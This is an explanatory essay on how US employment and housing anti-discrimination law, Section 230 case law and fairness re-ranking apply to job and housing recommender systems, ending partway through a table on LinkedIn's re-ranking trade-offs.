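# Anti-discrimination law for job and housing recommendations, and what compliance is worth to platforms

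## What the law forbids and how it reaches recommendations

A recommender system is software that selects items for a person from a large collection and ranks them. Job boards use recommenders to match vacancies with job seekers and to rank candidates for recruiters. Property portals use them to rank homes, and social networks use them to decide who sees an advertisement for a job or a flat. People may never hear of a job or home that the software ranked low.

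In the United States, four federal statutes forbid discrimination in employment and housing: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Each covers certain characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, and people who share one form a protected group. Congress wrote these laws with personnel managers and landlords in mind, before anyone ranked applicants by machine learning. Whether they apply to a recommender depends on how it ranks results, who operates it, and which of two legal theories a claimant can use.

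### How a recommender produces an order

Most recommenders work in stages. The system first narrows the pool with filters, for example to vacancies within thirty miles or to applicants who hold a licence. A statistical model trained on past behaviour then predicts how likely each remaining item is to lead to an event such as a click, an application or a message from a recruiter. The system combines these predictions into a score, often a weighted sum, and on advertising platforms the score also reflects the advertiser's bid. Finally, it sorts the items by score and shows the top of the list.

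Sorting can turn a small difference in prediction into a large difference in exposure. Suppose an employer pays for 1,000 showings of an advertisement for warehouse work, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online. The model predicts a 2.2% chance that each man will click and a 2.0% chance that each woman will. If the system ranks people by this prediction and fills the showings from the top, all 1,000 go to men. Real predictions vary within each group, so real splits are less extreme, but they arise in the same way.

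A disparity can enter at any of these stages. Carroll (2024), in *Artificial Intolerance*, a law review article on housing, considers the training data the most worrying source, because a model trained on decades of discriminatory decisions reproduces their pattern. Deleting race or sex from the data does not fix this, since other fields act as proxies, as postcodes can for race and employment gaps can for sex. The choice of what to predict can also create a disparity. A model trained to predict clicks learns who has tended to click on a kind of job, not who could do it. Filters can exclude a group outright. The system's output also affects its later training data. People who never see an advertisement cannot click on it, so the next round of data contains little evidence that they were interested.

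### Whom the statutes bind

| Statute | Characteristics | Who must comply | Rule on advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Employers with 15 or more employees, their agents, employment agencies, unions | These bodies may not publish a job notice that indicates a preference |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Age, from 40 upwards | Employers with 20 or more employees, their agents, employment agencies, unions | The same rule, for age |
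| Americans with Disabilities Act (employment part) | Disability | Employers with 15 or more employees, their agents, employment agencies, unions | No separate clause; the general ban covers application procedures |
| Fair Housing Act | Race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status (children in the household), national origin | Anyone who refuses a dwelling or makes it unavailable, with exemptions for some small owners; firms that lend on, sell, broker or appraise homes | Nobody may make, print or publish a notice that indicates a preference |

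A job platform is rarely the employer of the people it ranks, so a claimant under the three employment statutes has to fit it into another category. One is the employment agency, which Title VII defines as anyone who regularly undertakes to find workers for an employer or openings for workers, whether or not they are paid for it. Under the U.S. Code, such an agency may not "fail or refuse to refer" a person for employment, or classify people, because of race or sex. A site that sends a recruiter some candidates and withholds others does something close to referring. The other category is the employer's agent, which fits best when the employer has handed over part of the screening. Neither category easily fits a general social network.

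Housing law reaches further because Congress defined the offence by its result. The U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices* makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a dwelling, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of a protected characteristic. The provision is not limited to owners, and Carroll lists courts that have applied the Act to lenders, insurers, developers and municipalities. Courts have disagreed about how far it extends to a company that only supplies a score to a landlord.

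Employment and housing law also differ on advertising. Title VII covers employers, agencies and unions that place a notice, but not the newspaper that prints it. The housing clause has no such list, so a publisher can break it by running a landlord's discriminatory notice. The corresponding federal rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Discriminatory advertisements, statements and notices* (2014), covers the choice of media or locations as well as wording. That choice is discriminatory if it keeps part of the market from learning about homes because of a protected characteristic. The drafters were thinking of newspapers and billboards, but an audience setting on an advertising platform also controls who learns about a home. Section 230 gives online publishers a defence that newspapers lack, by shielding them from liability for content that others supply.

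Steering means guiding home seekers towards or away from areas because of a protected characteristic. The Fair Housing Act does not use the word, but courts derive the ban from its phrase "otherwise make unavailable". An agent who shows black buyers only homes in black neighbourhoods has closed off the rest of the market to them. Federal housing regulations give further examples, such as exaggerating a district's drawbacks or telling buyers that they would not feel comfortable among the neighbours. An attempt is enough, even if it does not sway the buyer. Some older decisions, however, define steering as something a broker says or does with the intention of influencing a buyer's choice on racial lines. Software that has learned from clicks to show different districts to different groups has no intention in that sense. A claimant would have to prove what its operator intended, or rely on the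 theory of disparate impact, which does not depend on motive.

### Disparate treatment: the iTutorGroup case

Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal employment discrimination law, sued three companies trading as iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to EEOC (2022), the companies had programmed their recruitment software to reject older applicants, and it had turned away more than 200. The trade publication HR Dive reported that the alleged cut-offs were 55 for women and 60 for men. One applicant was rejected immediately after giving her real date of birth. About a day later she reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise the same details, and iTutorGroup offered her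 an interview.

The companies denied the allegations but settled in September 2023 for $365,000 and other relief, as EEOC (2023) announced. The alleged mechanism did not require machine learning, only a check of the applicant's date of birth. That simplicity also made the evidence clear, because the applicant changed only that field and the outcome changed. Outsiders can seldom run such a test on a ranking that weighs several hundred features.

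Disparate treatment does not require hostility. An engineer who includes sex as a model input because it improves click prediction has still made sex a reason for the result, and Title VII makes it unlawful for a protected characteristic to be even one "motivating factor" among several. A narrow exception allows an employer to select by religion, sex or national origin, but not race, where that is a genuine occupational qualification reasonably necessary to the business. The statute also expressly bars business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination, so efficiency does not excuse it.

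### Disparate impact: three steps

Most disparities in recommenders come from proxies and predictions that nobody chose with a protected group in mind. Disparate impact is the legal theory that covers them. Under it, a neutral practice is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and lacks sufficient justification. The theory began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the employer required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither had a significant relation to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent. In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win, and in 1991 Congress reversed part of that decision and wrote the theory into Title VII.

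A claim now proceeds in three steps. The claimant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity.

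A recruiting site that ranks candidates by the predicted chance that a recruiter will contact them might place women with career breaks near the bottom.

At the first step, a claimant must normally identify which element of a decision process causes the disparate impact, which is difficult with a learned model whose features interact. Under Title VII, however, if the elements of the process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

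Many recommenders are weak at the second step, where the legal test is whether the practice relates to the job. A model can predict recruiters' clicks well without meeting that test, because past recruiters may have avoided candidates with career breaks for reasons unrelated to performance.

On the third step, Carroll points out that a prediction problem usually has many workable models, which weigh the same factors differently and reach different decisions about individuals, and that the number of possible models grows with the number of factors. If one of them matches the accuracy of the site's model with a smaller gap between men and women, the site will struggle to defend its own. The claimant must show that such an alternative exists, but searching for one is easy for whoever holds the data and close to impossible for anyone else.

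Housing follows a similar sequence. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a non-profit argued that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It also required a robust causal link between a specific policy and the disparity, so that defendants would not adopt quotas to protect themselves. At the second step, a landlord or lender must show a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest, and Carroll notes that a speculative interest is not enough. Federal guidance from 2016 applied this requirement to criminal records. Under it, a landlord who rejects everyone with an arrest, including people who were never convicted, cannot show that the policy protects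 other residents.

The theory is weaker for age. An employer can defend a practice that rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring claims under it. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that screen out people with disabilities unless the criteria are job-related and necessary, and it requires reasonable accommodation. One person whom a test wrongly excludes can therefore have a claim without any group statistics.

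The two theories can conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit. Title VII also forbids adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. A platform that notices a disparity therefore cannot simply add points for the group that does worse. Even re-ranking, which reorders scored results to meet an additional goal, needs care. *Ricci* still allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that every group has a fair chance. For a recommender, the nearest equivalent is choosing among models before launch and then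 applying the chosen model to everyone alike.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, objects even to that choice, treating a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. It argues more broadly that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. New Haven's conduct gives that worry some support, but *Ricci* also shows that a court can reject such decisions without abandoning disparate impact. The opinion would let an employer pass the second step by showing only that a practice is rational or helpful to a valid business purpose, a test that a click-based ranking would meet far more easily. The opinion changes how the federal government enforces the law, but the National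 Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that it does not amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual starting point for deciding how large a disparity must be is a rule of thumb that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text still in force in 2024, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for such a disparity (EEOC, 2024).

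Suppose an employer interviews 30 of 100 women who apply and 45 of 100 men. The selection rates are 30% and 45%, and dividing one by the other gives the impact ratio:

0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67

This is below 0.8, so the rule signals a disparity. If 36 women had been interviewed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the rule would not have signaled one. On a standard statistical test, a gap as large as 30 against 45 would arise by chance about 3% of the time if both groups were equally likely to be interviewed.

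With the same rates but smaller groups, say 6 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men, the impact ratio is still 0.67, but chance alone would produce such a gap about a third of the time. With even smaller groups, the ratio is close to useless. If an employer had five applicants from each group and tossed a fair coin for each applicant, the ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 74% of cases, even though the procedure is neutral. With 100 applicants from each group, it would still fall below 0.8 roughly one time in nine. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. Agencies may then look at results over a longer period or at the same procedure in use elsewhere.

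On large platforms, by contrast, a disparity can pass the four-fifths test and still be too large to attribute to chance. If a system selects 46,000 of 100,000 women and 50,000 of 100,000 men, the impact ratio is 0.92, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, and about 4,000 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. Under the guidelines, differences that pass the test can still constitute adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. The ratio can also hide a disparity when selection rates are high. A tenant-screening tool that accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another also has an impact ratio of 0.92, but it rejects the second group at five times the rate of the first.

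With a ranking, unlike a pass mark, it is unclear what counts as selection. A recruiter may look at ten names or at fifty, and the ratio can differ at each cutoff. Designers of recommenders should also take seriously the guidelines' warning that evidence good enough to justify a test as a pass/fail screen may not be good enough to justify ranking people by their scores. The guidelines let agencies infer a disparity when records are missing and a group is under-represented in the job, so an employer gains little by not keeping records. They cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability. They may not last, since the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the ratio would still be a convenient measure without them.

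### What compliance is worth

Compliance value is what a platform gains by meeting a legal duty: the sanctions, litigation and lost business it avoids, and the access to markets it keeps. The part that concerns lawsuits starts from expected liability,

E = p × C + D

where p is the probability of a successful claim, C is what such a claim would cost and D is the expected cost of defence, which the platform bears even if it wins. Suppose a platform puts p at 2% a year, C at $10 million and D at $150,000. Its expected liability is then $350,000. A redesign that halves both p and D brings the figure down to $175,000, and the $175,000 saved is the first component of its compliance value. Customers who insist on a lawful product add to it. Against it stand the costs of the redesign: engineering time, lost advertising revenue and perhaps less relevant results.

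Public enforcement alone makes p look very small. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 lawsuits by the EEOC on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the agency receives more than 88,000 complaints a year, so it files roughly one suit for every 900 complaints. That ratio understates a company's exposure because many complaints end in a settlement and workers can sue on their own. But it also overstates exposure because people complain only when they know that something happened, and this probably matters more for recommenders. The iTutorGroup applicant received a rejection and had a way to test it, while a woman to whom a platform never showed a vacancy has no rejection to alert her and no way to test what happened.

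The cost of a claim can also be modest. iTutorGroup's settlement comes to at most about $1,800 for each of the 200 or so applicants whom the software rejected. Class actions against large platforms can cost far more, and a court order to rebuild a product may cost more than the damages.

Uncertainty about the law also affects the sum, but it is hard to tell in which direction. A company that tests its system for disparities can fix them before anyone sues, but it also creates a record that a claimant may later obtain. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) described how the Justice Department's opinion complicates the decision whether to keep testing. When federal enforcement recedes, p falls for claims that only an agency would have brought, but the risk from private claimants and states remains.

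All of this is private value to the platform, separate from the benefit to the people the law protects. Suppose the redesign above lets 2,000 women a year see vacancies they would otherwise have missed, and 100 of them find jobs that pay $5,000 more. They gain $500,000 a year, none of which appears in the platform's accounts. Some of that gain may come at the expense of men who would otherwise have taken those jobs, so the figure may overstate the net gain to society, but the statutes exist to secure the women's gain. The private value and the benefit to protected people can change independently. For example, a stricter court raises compliance value without helping anyone whom the platform already treats fairly, and a disparity that nobody can detect harms people while costing the platform nothing.

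### A limit or a price

A platform can treat a legal duty as a limit on its rankings or as a cost to weigh against what they earn. Let R be what a ranking earns, in revenue or relevance, and let d be the disparity it produces. If the duty is a limit, the platform chooses the ranking with the highest R among those whose d is below some threshold, regardless of how much more it could earn by exceeding that threshold. If the duty is a cost, the platform maximises R − λd, where λ is the expected legal cost of one more unit of disparity.

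In simple cases the two methods can yield the same ranking. Every limit has a shadow price, the amount of the main objective lost when the limit tightens by one unit, and setting λ equal to it leads to the same choice. The methods give different results when circumstances change. If a new advertising format doubles the profit from uneven delivery, the platform that pays a price for disparity will accept more of it, while the platform that observes a limit will keep d where it was and forgo more money. If enforcement weakens, λ falls and the first platform will again allow more disparity.

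The view that a legal duty is a price has a respected source in Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in an 1897 lecture that the duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that whoever breaks it will have to pay damages. The best argument for applying this view to recommenders is practical. Almost any ranking produces some disparity for some group, and eliminating every gap could make the results useless to everyone, including the people the law protects. Someone has to decide how much relevance to give up for how much equality. An explicit price lets others inspect that decision and directs effort to the disparities that are cheapest to remove. Companies are also unsure what courts will require, so they can hardly avoid thinking in probabilities.

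Those who see the law as a limit reply that damages work as a price only if they reflect the harm. If one violation in a hundred leads to a successful claim, damages would have to be a hundred times the harm for the expected payment to match it, and American awards are not set that way. A platform that pays its expected liability therefore pays far less than the harm it causes, and the people it harms never agreed to the exchange. They also argue that even if damages were high enough, the rejected applicant would still have a claim to equal treatment, and the platform's profit would not justify ignoring it. The law's remedies fit this view, because a court can order a company to stop discriminating as well as to pay.

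The text of Title VII supports the limit most clearly for disparate treatment, where no business reason counts. iTutorGroup could not have defended an age cut-off by showing that it saved more than $365,000. For disparate impact, the statute allows some weighing but restricts what a court may consider. An employer can cite the needs of the job, which do not obviously include a platform's advertising revenue. Cost matters mainly at the third step. In a 1988 case, four Supreme Court justices wrote that the expense of an alternative bears on whether it would be equally effective, and Congress later tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood in June 1989. An operator therefore has little room to refuse a change that narrows a gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but it can argue in court against one that would sacrifice a great deal.

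## Roommates.com: questions, filters and platform immunity

An online platform may never have to justify its rankings in court, because Section 230 can end a lawsuit before a judge considers whether anyone discriminated. Congress passed it in 1996, after a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's libellous message because Prodigy had deleted some other messages. A competitor that reviewed nothing had escaped liability, so the law was penalising services for moderating. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, but the service loses that protection for content it helped create or develop, even in part. The leading case on how much help forfeits the protection concerns Roommates.com, a website that matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one.

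### Menus and a blank box

The site had about 150,000 active listings and earned money from advertising and subscriptions. Before members could search or post, they had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. Members with a room to offer also had to say whether straight men, gay men, straight women or lesbians lived there, and members looking for a room chose whom they would live with. Members answered through drop-down menus. The site displayed their answers on a profile page and used them to decide which listings a search returned and which members it emailed about a new room. A gay man, for example, received no email about a room whose owner accepted only straight men, straight women and lesbians.

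Registration ended with an empty text box for "Additional Comments", which only paying subscribers could read. Some members used it to ask for white roommates or to rule out black Muslims.

Two Californian fair housing groups sued Roommates.com in 2003, arguing that the site did online what a housing broker may not do in an office. The trial judge dismissed their federal claims, citing Section 230, and they appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In April 2008 an eleven-judge panel reversed much of that decision. In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), Chief Judge Alex Kozinski examined the site feature by feature.

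Section 230 did not apply to the questions because the site had written them itself, which made them the easiest part of the case. A broker may not ask a buyer's race in person, and Kozinski reasoned that an unlawful question does not become lawful when it is asked online.

Immunity for the answers was a harder question, because members supplied them. The majority held that the site had helped to develop the answers by requiring members to choose from a short list. The site objected that each member took the final step of publishing the profile. Kozinski replied that a projectionist may push the last button before a film appears, but that does not make him its sole producer. The site also lost immunity for its filtered search and emails, because it had chosen to hide listings based on sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

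The site kept its immunity for comments in the text box because it gave members no specific guidance on what to write, published their comments unaltered, and could not have found the unlawful ones without reading them all. The fair housing groups argued that the earlier questions encouraged members to state discriminatory preferences in the box too. The majority considered that encouragement too weak to matter and added that courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity.

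### The material contribution test

Under the majority's test, a website develops unlawful content, and so loses its protection, if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Improving or organising the content is not enough. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message stays immune, but one who deletes the word "not" from a statement that someone did not steal an artwork loses immunity, because the deletion makes an innocent message libellous. A search engine keeps its protection when somebody types "white roommate" into it, because it only supplies a neutral tool. A dating site may require members to state their sex and race, and may let others search by them, because people may lawfully choose a partner on those grounds.

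The same menu can therefore be protected on a dating site but not on a housing site. Judge Margaret McKeown, joined by two colleagues in dissenting on the profiles and filters, thought this was backwards, because a court would have to consider whether the content was unlawful before it could decide whether the site was immune. She argued that a member who picks an answer from a menu is the only author of that answer. She also pointed out that the statute's description of protected services includes tools that filter, choose and organise content. Kozinski answered that a court need only examine what kind of claim the plaintiff brings, and that a site without immunity can still win on the merits.

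His answer addresses the logical objection but not the practical one. In the formula for expected liability, immunity lowers both p, the probability of a successful claim, and D, the cost of defence. A site that has to argue about what its menus contribute to an alleged offence spends part of D even if it eventually wins, as Roommates.com did.

### Why the site won in the end

When the case returned to the trial court, the judge found that the site had violated both the Fair Housing Act and California law. He ordered it to stop collecting, matching and publishing these preferences, and awarded the fair housing groups $494,714.40 in legal fees. The site appealed, and in February 2012 the appeals court set aside both the order and the award in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC* (Kozinski, 2012). The Act covers the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which the judges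 interpreted as an independent living unit rather than part of one.

The wider reading would also have raised a constitutional problem, because the government would have been regulating whom people live with. Kozinski gave as examples a woman who wants a female roommate for modesty or safety and an Orthodox Jew who needs a roommate to respect the rules of a kosher kitchen. Because members could lawfully choose roommates on such grounds, the site could lawfully help them. One judge dissented from applying the same reasoning to California's statute.

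The site had spent about eight years defending features that turned out to be lawful. If it had removed them after the 2008 ruling, it would have reduced its legal risk but deprived members of a choice they valued and were entitled to make. The 2012 decision does not help a landlord who lets a self-contained flat, or a platform that filters applicants for such a flat. It also left the 2008 test for Section 230 in place.

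### Craigslist and the visible landlord

Three weeks before the 2008 Roommates.com ruling, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled for Craigslist, a classifieds site that worked like one large text box. Some of its housing notices said "NO MINORITIES" or "No children", and a civil rights group had sued under the Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory notices. Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook (2008) wrote in *Chicago Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Inc. v. Craigslist, Inc* that Craigslist could break the ban only as a publisher, and that Section 230 forbids courts to treat it as the publisher of other people's notices. He also found that Craigslist had not caused the discrimination merely by providing a place to post. It offered no discount for discriminatory wording, for example.

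Easterbrook also considered how hard it would be to screen notices. Users posted more than 30 million a month, and Craigslist had fewer than 30 staff, so each employee would have had to check over a million. Software that blocked the word "white" would also block a notice for a red brick house with white trim. He suggested that the group sue the landlords instead, since their candid notices made them easy to find. That remedy works only if people can see the discrimination, and they can't when a filter hides the notice.

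### From menus to ad delivery

Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, searched Facebook for housing in Manhattan and got no advertisements. In early 2019 she sat beside a white friend while both ran the same search, and the friend received more advertisements, for homes in places Vargas preferred. Vargas and others sued, alleging that landlords had used Facebook's targeting menus to exclude people like them. The trial judge dismissed the suit. According to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Discrimination Claims Over Former Ad-Targeting Options*, he considered the menus neutral because Facebook did not require advertisers to use them and had designed them for many kinds of business.

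In the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), two of three judges disagreed. Facebook had created the categories, decided which ones applied to each user, and given advertisers simple menus for excluding whole groups. It required users to state their age and gender but inferred other traits from their activity. The majority thought this inference made Facebook more of a developer than Roommates.com, because users might never have meant to reveal those traits. Facebook argued that advertisers didn't have to use the menus and that many used them lawfully. The majority replied that Facebook had promoted the tools specifically to housing firms. The third judge would have dismissed the case for lack of a concrete injury, because Vargas had not said whether the extra advertisements her friend saw were paid, and the menus affected only paid ones.

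The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling*, objected that a platform could now lose protection just for offering options that no advertiser had selected. The 2008 opinion partly supports him, because Kozinski had assured operators of immunity if they neither encouraged illegal content nor required users to enter it, and Facebook did not require any advertiser to exclude anyone. The stronger argument for the majority is that Facebook itself worked out who was a parent and then withheld the advertisement. The decision is not binding precedent, but a court in California relied on it three months later.

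That case concerned insurance, which the federal employment and housing statutes do not cover. Samantha Liapes, aged 48, alleged that Facebook had not shown her life insurance advertisements because insurers had limited them to younger people or to men. She sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers all kinds of businesses but, for claims like hers, prohibits only intentional discrimination. Besides the menus, she challenged Lookalike Audiences, a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. She also challenged ad delivery, in which Facebook chooses who within the selected audience sees an advertisement. If an advertiser selects an audience of 500,000 and buys 50,000 showings, Facebook has to decide who receives them. Liapes alleged that Facebook relied heavily on age and gender to make this choice, even when the advertiser had not set limits on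 either.

In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the California Court of Appeal allowed the case to proceed. The court treated the claim as intentional discrimination, not disparate impact, because the tools allegedly used age and gender as inputs. It held that Facebook's revenue from better-matched advertisements was no defence, since the pursuit of profit "can never serve as an excuse for prohibited discrimination". It also refused Section 230 protection for the delivery algorithm because Facebook's own analysis determined who received each advertisement.

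The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE, 2023), a think tank, argued that with so many advertisers and auctions, some correlation between ad delivery and protected characteristics is probably inevitable, so the ruling amounted to strict liability. That would be a good objection to a rule based on correlation alone, but the judges relied on the alleged use of age and gender and treated the skewed results only as supporting evidence. Goldman (2023), in *Does California’s Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, found a clearer gap in the ruling. When the judges let Liapes accuse Facebook of aiding and abetting the insurers, they did not mention a recent Supreme Court decision on what aiding and abetting requires.

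Vargas and Liapes both complained partly about advertisers' choices. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, only over how its algorithm delivers advertisements. It alleged that the algorithm steers advertisements for for-profit colleges disproportionately to black users and those for public universities disproportionately to white users. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* described the suit as one of the few that concern delivery alone.

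In her July 2025 *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court held that Section 230 protects a platform only from claims over harms that originate in third-party content. The alleged harm came from Meta's decisions about who saw the colleges' advertisements, not from what the advertisements said. It did not matter that Meta needed the advertisements to make those decisions. This reasoning suits recommenders better than the material contribution test, because a ranking changes who sees an item without changing the item. Williams also allowed a disparate impact claim under the District of Columbia's human rights law, so the plaintiff may not have to prove intent. However, this is a trial court's ruling on allegations, and appeals courts may disagree.

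A platform that uses demographic data does not lose its immunity in every kind of case. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Suit Against Meta Over Ads For Counterfeits* covered a suit whose plaintiff also pointed to Meta's demographic questions and algorithm. The judge dismissed the suit because the plaintiff had not shown how either contributed to the fraud.

### What a platform gives up

A compulsory question about a protected characteristic is risky if the law forbids asking it, or if the platform uses the answer to decide who sees a home or a job. Making the question optional leaves gaps in the data, so matching gets worse. Deleting the question also removes the information a platform needs to measure disparities. A platform loses less if it keeps the answers for measurement but blocks its search and ranking systems from using them.

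Removing an exclusion menu makes advertising less efficient. Suppose 1,000 showings cost $10, and 2% of one group click but only 1% of another. An advertiser who reaches only the first group gets 20 clicks at 50 cents each. If the showings are split equally between the groups, the advertiser gets 15 clicks at about 67 cents each. NetChoice (2023), a trade association for internet companies, argued that targeting also benefits users by bringing them offers they want. The loss may be real when the product is a shaving kit, but employers and landlords were never entitled to save money by excluding a protected group. Facebook has removed exclusion options for housing, job and credit advertisements under a settlement. *Liapes* could cost it more, because the Unruh Act covers businesses of every kind. In its petition against the ruling, quoted in MediaPost's *Recent Ruling Against Meta Threatens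 Ad Targeting, Tech Industry Warns*, Meta warned of effects "as widespread as they are serious".

For a learned ranking, the platform's loss depends on how much of the ranking it changes. In the earlier warehouse job example, ranking by predicted clicks gave all 1,000 showings to men, for an expected 22 clicks. Splitting the showings equally between men and women would produce 21, a loss of less than 5%. The platform would lose far more if it abandoned prediction entirely, because real rankings also use people's interests and past behaviour. The loss is smaller if the platform removes only age and sex from the inputs. This also weakens a claim like Liapes's, but it does not prevent a disparate impact claim if proxies produce the same result.

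Platforms risk the least liability from neutral tools such as a blank text box or a general keyword search, and removing these tools can cost them revenue. Roommates.com, for example, charged members to read the comments others wrote in its text box. Those comments included the site's most openly racist statements, while the menus that lost immunity did not mention race. A platform that replaces its menus with a text box can therefore reduce its own liability without helping any of the people its members turn away.

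## LinkedIn's recruiter search: balancing who appears in a ranking

LinkedIn sells employers a search tool called Recruiter. An employer enters a job title, skills and a location, and LinkedIn lists the matching members, ordered by a score. The order affects who gets a message, even if the employer doesn't want to exclude anyone. Some years ago LinkedIn discovered that its matching software was referring more men than women for open jobs. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), the software ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply or to answer a recruiter, and men often pursue new jobs more aggressively than women.

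In 2018 LinkedIn added a step that reorders candidates after scoring. The change was meant to make search results reflect the gender balance of the underlying talent pool, according to the trade magazine Recruiter (*LinkedIn launches gender diversity insights in products*, 2018). *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the method and reports the results of a test on live recruiters.

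### Filling ten places

The re-ranker starts from a target share for each group. LinkedIn inferred members' gender and set the targets to the shares of men and women among the people who matched a search. If 40 of 100 matches are women, the target for women is 40%. At each place in the list, the re-ranker multiplies 40% by the number of places so far, then rounds down to get the minimum number of women and up to get the maximum. For example, 40% of three places is 1.2, so the first three places must include at least one woman and at most two. The re-ranker sets limits for men the same way, using 60%.

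LinkedIn's DetGreedy algorithm then fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

| Place | Women allowed so far | Order by score | Order after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | Man, 95 | Man, 95 |
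| 2 | 0 to 1 | Man, 93 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | Man, 91 | Woman, 90 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | Woman, 90 | Man, 91 |
| 5 | 2 | Man, 88 | Woman, 83 |
| 6 | 2 to 3 | Man, 86 | Man, 88 |
| 7 | 2 to 3 | Man, 84 | Man, 86 |
| 8 | 3 to 4 | Woman, 83 | Woman, 79 |
| 9 | 3 to 4 | Man, 82 | Man, 84 |
| 10 | 4 | Man, 80 | Woman, 76 |

Places 3, 5, 8 and 10 go to women to meet the minimum, and each of the other places goes to the remaining candidate with the highest score. In the first ten, two women with scores of 79 and 76 replace two men with scores of 82 and 80.

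This procedure can always meet every minimum with two or three groups, but it can fail with four or more. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two smallest groups have the best-scored candidates. Those candidates take the first two places. Each large group must then have a candidate in the top three, but only one place is left. A platform that wants to balance sex and race together would soon run into this problem, because combining them creates at least four groups. Geyik and colleagues also designed an algorithm that always meets the minimums, but in their simulations its rankings were less relevant than DetGreedy's.

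LinkedIn corrected the order after scoring instead of retraining its models, partly because one component could then serve many models. (Meta later adjusted bids for housing advertisements for a similar purpose.) The disadvantage is that the target is based on the pool left after the recruiter's filters, so the re-ranker can correct skew in the scores but not in the filters. If the recruiter requires ten years of unbroken experience and the share of women in the pool falls to 20%, the re-ranker's target will be two women in every ten candidates.

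### What each place costs

The ten highest scores in the example add up to 872. After re-ranking, the total is 865, a loss of 7 points, or 0.8%. Search engineers usually give more weight to the top of a list, because users look there first. With the standard weights, which fall with the logarithm of the position, the loss is 0.6%.

LinkedIn treated balance as a limit, but it could have given it a price. Let R be the total relevance of the first ten and d the number of women missing compared with the target of four. A platform that sets a limit L solves

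maximise R, subject to d ≤ L

while a platform that puts a weight λ on each missing woman solves

maximise R − λd.

The table below shows the best available list for each number of women, assuming that the fifth-best woman scores 70. The impact ratio compares the share of the 40 women who reach the first ten with the share of the 60 men who do.

| Women in the first ten | Relevance (R) | Points lost by the latest swap | Impact ratio |
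|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 872 | None | 0.38 |
| 3 | 871 | 1 | 0.64 |
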